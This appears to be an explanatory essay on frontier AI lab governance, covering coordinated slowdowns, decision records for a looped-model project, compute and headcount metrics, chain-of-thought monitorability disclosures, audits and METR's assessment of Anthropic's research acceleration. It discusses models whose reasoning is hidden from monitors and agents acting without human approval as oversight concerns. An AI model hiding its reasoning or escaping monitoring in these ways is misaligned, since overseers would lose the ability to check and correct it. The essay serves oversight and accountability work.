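Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and *m* is how fast both firms' profits grow when they race. If profits grow by 10% a year and safety research advances at half of top speed, pacing is worthwhile when the risk is at least 5% a year. If safety research advances at 80% of top speed, that threshold falls to 2%. Each firm must still resist the temptation to pull ahead alone, which is stronger when companies can hide what their internal models can do.

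This suggests another reason to favour safety research: a pause leads to smaller losses when safety catches up sooner. But the model takes the speed of safety research as given, so it leaves out a lab's choice of what to work on. It also assumes that firms care only about their own profits. Companies that cared about everyone else's losses would find it easier to slow down.

### Who would have to agree

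Pachocki wants OpenAI to stay at the frontier, but he writes that the company will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety requirements, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. The summer pause makes the promise to withhold scaling somewhat more credible, though it followed an attack that made continuing hard to defend.

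Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September, concluded that no company could currently be trusted to develop AI that does a broad range of tasks better than people, according to CTech. Coxon was still optimistic that the leading companies and governments could slow the race together. On this view, companies can't arrange a slowdown by themselves, so a lab that waits for its competitors to slow down voluntarily will probably wait too long.

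Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) took a similar position on pauses. According to Fudan University's analysis, Anthropic expected a pause by one lab to accomplish much less than one that leading labs in several countries joined and could verify. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI argued in the same week that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules. Both positions are reasonable, but they also let a company carry on until somebody else acts.

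After Amodei called for a slower pace, Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis all publicly supported him within nine hours. In September, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that otherwise their proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) likewise points out that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. Anthropic's 14-day wait, announced in November, is a small unilateral step of this kind.

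AI companies have found it easier to agree in principle than on details. Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reported on 8 December that OpenAI and Anthropic were sharing data on how fast their models were improving, but still disagreed about how to measure progress and when to slow down.

An industry-wide standard for model designs that are hard to monitor, which Daniel Kokotajlo suggested to Pachocki, may be easier to start with. A shared limit on opaque serial depth, the amount of reasoning a model can do between readable words, would protect each lab from losing customers to a competitor with a less readable design. A company could follow it without giving up its lead, and labs could agree on it even if they can't agree on when AI is moving too fast.

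## Recording a decision and checking that it was carried out

If several labs agreed to limit opaque serial depth, each would want to know that the others were keeping to the limit. The same problem comes up inside a single lab. A research lead may decide in January to keep a project small, and by June nobody remembers what "small" meant or who was supposed to enforce it, so nobody can tell whether the project has outgrown the limit. Writing such decisions down would let staff, directors and outsiders compare the plan with what happened.

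### A record for one project

A usable record fits on a page, and whoever grants the compute completes it before the work starts. Suppose a lab wants to try a looped model, which can do more reasoning before it writes anything. With invented figures, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Direction chosen | Train looped prototypes at three sizes, running 20 of 60 layers up to four times |
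| Alternatives | A smaller standard model that writes more; more chips for the current design; waiting for a better monitor |
| Expected effect on risk | Monitors now catch 900 of 1,000 planted cases of misbehaviour. The project team expects 870–900 with the looped model; the monitoring team expects 800–880 |
| Person responsible | The head of model design runs the project; the head of monitoring can stop it |
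| Compute and staff | 2% of research compute and eight people, with a quarter of both reserved for monitoring tests |
| Evidence that would reverse it | Monitors catch fewer than 850 cases on any prototype |
| Review date | 15 March 2027, or before any larger training run, whichever comes first |

The list of alternatives shows whether the lab considered spending more to keep the model's reasoning readable. The two risk estimates preserve a disagreement that a summary would probably omit. In March, the lab can check which team's estimate was closer. The person who can stop the project doesn't run it, because project leads usually find reasons to continue.

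The reversal condition needs enough test cases to distinguish a real fall from chance. A fall from 90 to 85 out of 100 cases could easily be chance, and the team could fairly argue for carrying on. The same proportional fall in 1,000 cases, from 900 to 850, is very unlikely to be chance.

A lab can't record its decisions for every experiment. It might require a record for any project that uses more than 1% of research compute and for any change to the information given to graders. The second requirement matters because a few lines of scoring code can affect monitorability more than a large project does. If the plan changes, the lab should add a dated entry explaining why and leave the original in place.

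Managers may resist for reasons other than the paperwork. Records could leak to rivals, though a lab can limit the damage by keeping the technical details in a separate file. A document that admits a risk could also be used as evidence in a lawsuit, and people who expect that will write as vaguely as they can. That problem has no complete solution, but reviewers could at least send back any record that doesn't include a number or a date.

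### What staff and directors can measure

Staff can compare the record with what they see. For example, a researcher on the looped model knows whether the two people reserved for monitoring tests are working on them. Directors see less of the daily work, so they need figures to make the same comparison.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and what that does to oversight. A few of them would also reveal a lab's priorities:

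- the number and seniority of researchers on each team;
- how the company divides compute among activities such as pretraining, experiments and running agents internally;
- how much AI tools speed up safety teams compared with capability teams;
- which actions agents may take without human approval.

Headcount and compute figures are most useful together. Suppose 10% of a lab's researchers work on safety and use 2% of its research compute. On average, each safety researcher then has less than a fifth of the compute that each of the lab's other researchers has. That may be fine, since some safety work needs little compute, but a director could ask whether the safety teams had requested more and what answer they got.

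The compute categories that Chan and colleagues suggest would not be enough to check the looped project, because "experimentation" covers both the prototypes and the tests of whether anyone can monitor them. The lab would have to tag each job with its project. Chan and colleagues propose software that classifies jobs as researchers submit them, which would make it harder to mislabel work, though the lab would still control the software.

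Surveys can compare teams with little effort, but their results need careful interpretation. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February, it found that the company had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". METR recommended larger samples and more detailed answer options. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. But the company's models were improving perhaps twice as fast as before. If safety researchers report a smaller speed-up than pretraining researchers, the difference may still be informative, provided both groups exaggerate to a similar degree.

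Companies would collect most of these figures themselves, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Many of the metrics also lag behind events, so a director might not learn until July that agents have been launching training runs since April, too late to stop the earlier runs.

Outsiders can estimate some of the same things from public sources, such as employees' LinkedIn profiles and a company's spending on compute, but these estimates are too coarse to reveal a single research direction. The paper recommends confidential reporting to governments, perhaps with only industry-wide totals published. Totals would protect each company's secrets but hide which company had changed its research direction.

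### What companies publish about readable reasoning

Monitorability is one area where outsiders can compare what companies disclose. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, recommends that developers give third parties access to chains of thought and report four indicators. These are the naturalness of the reasoning text (how much it reads like ordinary language), its faithfulness to how the model reached its answer, how well a monitor detects misbehaviour, and the uplift, or how much reading the chain of thought helps the monitor.

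The paper's audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them reported all four indicators. But each indicator had been reported by at least one frontier developer, so a company can hardly argue that any of the four is impossible to disclose.

All four describe a model that already exists. A lab could publish excellent figures for its current product while most of its designers worked on a successor that reasons without text. Redwood Research's September 2026 proposal tries to cover that earlier stage. It asks each company to publish a policy that explains:

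- which designs it thinks could allow much more hidden reasoning, and how it would identify them;
- what test results would convince it that such a design is still easy to monitor;
- how it will trade performance against monitorability when it develops new designs.

Companies would also disclose roughly what fraction of their research compute, and how many researchers, they devote to the designs in question. These figures are the closest anyone has come to proposing a public measure of research priorities. If a company promised to favour readable designs but the share of its research compute used for unreadable ones rose from 3% to 20%, outsiders would know to ask why.

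The separate reports on monitorability would cover internal prototypes as well as products, if they are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Redwood Research suggests repeating the reports about every six months. Outside evaluators could verify a model's depth without seeing its design, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. This would be much less intrusive than inspecting the code, but it would depend on an employee being willing to speak up.

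Redwood Research accepts that companies would have to reveal some intellectual property and thinks the public interest justifies it. But the disclosure might encourage the research it is meant to expose, because a rival that learns a leading lab has put 20% of its research compute into looped models could conclude that they work. A company could reduce this risk by giving the exact figure to an evaluator immediately and publishing only a broad range, such as "10–25%", several months later.

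### What auditors and embedded evaluators can see

Financial auditors read a company's confidential accounts and publish an opinion that investors can use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes something similar for AI safety and security. Auditors would verify a company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at the whole organisation, because a model can do harm without reaching a customer. They could interview staff and examine governance records and the allocation of compute.

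An auditor with that access could test whether a lab had stopped a project. Suppose the auditor picks 60 jobs at random from the cluster's logs, weighting each job by the compute it used, and asks staff to show what each was for. If the stopped project were still using 5% of the compute, the chance of missing it would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%.

But an auditor needs something to compare the logs with. No standard specifies how much compute a lab should spend on readable designs, so a lab that has never stated a priority can't fail this part of an audit. A decision record would state the lab's priority, and the auditor could then check whether the lab followed it.

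The calculation also assumes that the company keeps honest logs. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits. The first roughly matches the best current practice. They want the leading companies to reach the second soon, which would give auditors more access and make them less reliant on the company's word. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to do audits at the third or fourth. Findings can also go out of date within days or weeks, so the researchers want every audit to list the conditions under which its conclusions hold.

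One proposal for protecting trade secrets is to show the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Boards and some regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted one. A company that pays its auditor can pressure it, so the proposal includes an urgent search for other ways to fund audits.

Anthropic has started a version of this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company was giving a METR team access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and desks, but that Anthropic can make METR redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it can't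 share publicly, but an outsider would need this information most to check a research priority.

METR had already been working at Anthropic since August, assessing how fast the company's research was speeding up. The evaluators saw benchmark scores of unreleased models, internal training data and researchers' explanations of both. According to Brinsa, Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the assessment focused on whether Anthropic's internal capabilities were growing faster and how much of that was due to AI. Neither question is about how the company divides its chips among lines of research.

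### Anthropic's pace in 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) is the best available check of a company's claims about its pace against its actual pace. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

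acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

METR's main estimate of the acceleration is 1.9, which would mean, for example, that an index that had been rising by 10 points a year then rose by 19. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

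METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of it, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Chan and Huamani add that the gains might not extend to messier work that is hard to grade.

METR's finding is better treated as a baseline for judging what Anthropic does next than as a criticism of the company. Amodei called for a slower industry on 12 September, in the middle of the assessment. Although that timing looks bad for Anthropic, most of the progress METR measured came from decisions the company had made before then, and Amodei had named the acceleration as a reason for slowing down.

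Anthropic's August risk report is a fairer test of its candour. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public statement may have been accurate, but readers could not have known from it how close to 2 Anthropic thought the figure was. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

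Chan and colleagues note that a twofold speedup is also a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, defined as compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. METR's estimate uses a later period as its baseline, so it doesn't settle whether Anthropic has reached that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

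Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, since a description of what made Anthropic faster could also help its rivals. But Anthropic decided what to redact, and it benefits from secrecy. METR could at least disclose where redactions affected its conclusions.

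Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked about the findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and now the company's responsible scaling officer, later replied on X. According to Brinsa, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to determine by how much. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive.

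A second assessment a year later could show whether the pace had changed, but not whether Anthropic had kept its promise to wait 14 days before using each new model for capability research. If a generation takes 120 days and the wait delays it by 5, an acceleration of 1.9 falls to about 1.8, and METR's uncertainty is many times larger than that difference. To check the promise, an evaluator would need the date training ended and a log of who used the model over the next two weeks. Both are easy to record and reveal little to a competitor.

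### Why paper counts are a weak measure

Before companies let evaluators in, researchers often had to judge the companies' priorities by what they published. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published from January 2022 to July 2024, and sorted them into nine approaches. They found few or no papers on the safety of groups of agents, on systems designed to be safe from the start, or on deliberately flawed models built for study. The gap on groups of agents looks important in hindsight, because some agent teams later did much worse than single agents at the sepsis task.

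Such a count can reveal a neglected subject, but it is a poor guide to how much a company cares about safety. One paper may take two people a summer, while another takes twenty people a year. As Delaney and colleagues acknowledge, companies also have good reasons to keep some safety research private, such as details of how attackers get past their safeguards. And a lab can double its count by relaxing its publication rules, without starting any new projects.

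A team can also publish prominent work while short of resources. OpenAI's Superalignment team released a paper on using weak models to supervise stronger ones in December 2023. Five months later, Jan Leike complained that the team had been struggling to get compute.

### Decisions in name only

Staff or an auditor can often tell that a decision has had little effect without judging whether it was wise. There are four signs to look for:

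- **No budget.** The company has announced a priority, but nobody can name the chips or people assigned to it. OpenAI's pledge to Superalignment had a percentage but apparently no delivery schedule.
- **No stopping condition.** Until OpenAI states its limit on how far monitoring may degrade, nobody can tell whether it has been reached.
- **Exceptions without a record.** A manager lets one prototype exceed the depth ceiling because of a deadline, then another. Each exception may be justified, but after ten of them the ceiling no longer restricts anything. Chan and colleagues point out a similar weakness in lists of what agents may do, since staff may grant exceptions easily or approve requests without reading them.
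- **Resources that reappear in similar work.** The lab closes its looped-model project, and the same eight people start one on "efficient inference" that also trains looped models.

The last sign is the easiest to miss because every document about the closed project will be accurate. Outsiders still don't know how OpenAI's other models used the compute freed by its restrictions on Astra. When a lab closes a project, it can make such movements visible by also recording where the project's people and chips went. Someone outside the team should then check that entry against the job logs three and six months later, because a project that returns under a new name probably won't do so in the first week.
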